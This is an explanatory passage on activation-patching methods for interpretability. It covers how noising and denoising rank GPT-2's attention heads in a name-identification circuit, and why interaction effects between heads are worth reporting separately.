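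Denoising can miss heads that a model needs. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used it to rank GPT-2's heads, eight of the nine heads that detect the repeated name dropped out of the top 26. Using more similar prompt pairs can also hide heads. When the two names were swapped instead of replaced, noising and denoising nearly agreed, but noising then left all four of the heads that work like L5H5 out of the top 26, although L5H5 had ranked second with unrelated names. Measuring direct contributions would also miss such heads, because they affect the output through other heads. For groups of components, removing every interaction would require testing all the combinations, which is impossible for a large model.

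Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the interaction and reporting it separately. There is a precedent in medicine, where in one study of patients with stomach complaints, alcohol seemed to promote infection with the bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and prevent it in older ones. Averaging over both groups would have hidden the most useful finding. In GPT-2, a head's denoising score and its interaction together distinguished heads that write the answer, heads that prepare information for other heads, and heads that work against the answer.

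This worked partly because Wang and colleagues had already established what those heads do. The sign of the interaction is ambiguous without that knowledge. Heads that detect the repeated name and heads that write against the right name both have positive interactions, yet their cross-interactions with the same four heads have opposite signs. The scores also varied widely between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the denoising score's standard deviation was larger than its average.

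Reporting is still the better default for vision transformers, where few heads have established roles. Measuring both directions only doubles the number of patched runs, and a single score is enough if the two agree. If they don't, or if a head has a large direct contribution but a small total effect, the researcher can ablate that head and recompute the direct contributions of all later submodules in one more pass. Any submodule whose contribution rises is a candidate for joint ablation, so the search can start with a handful of pairs instead of all 12,090.
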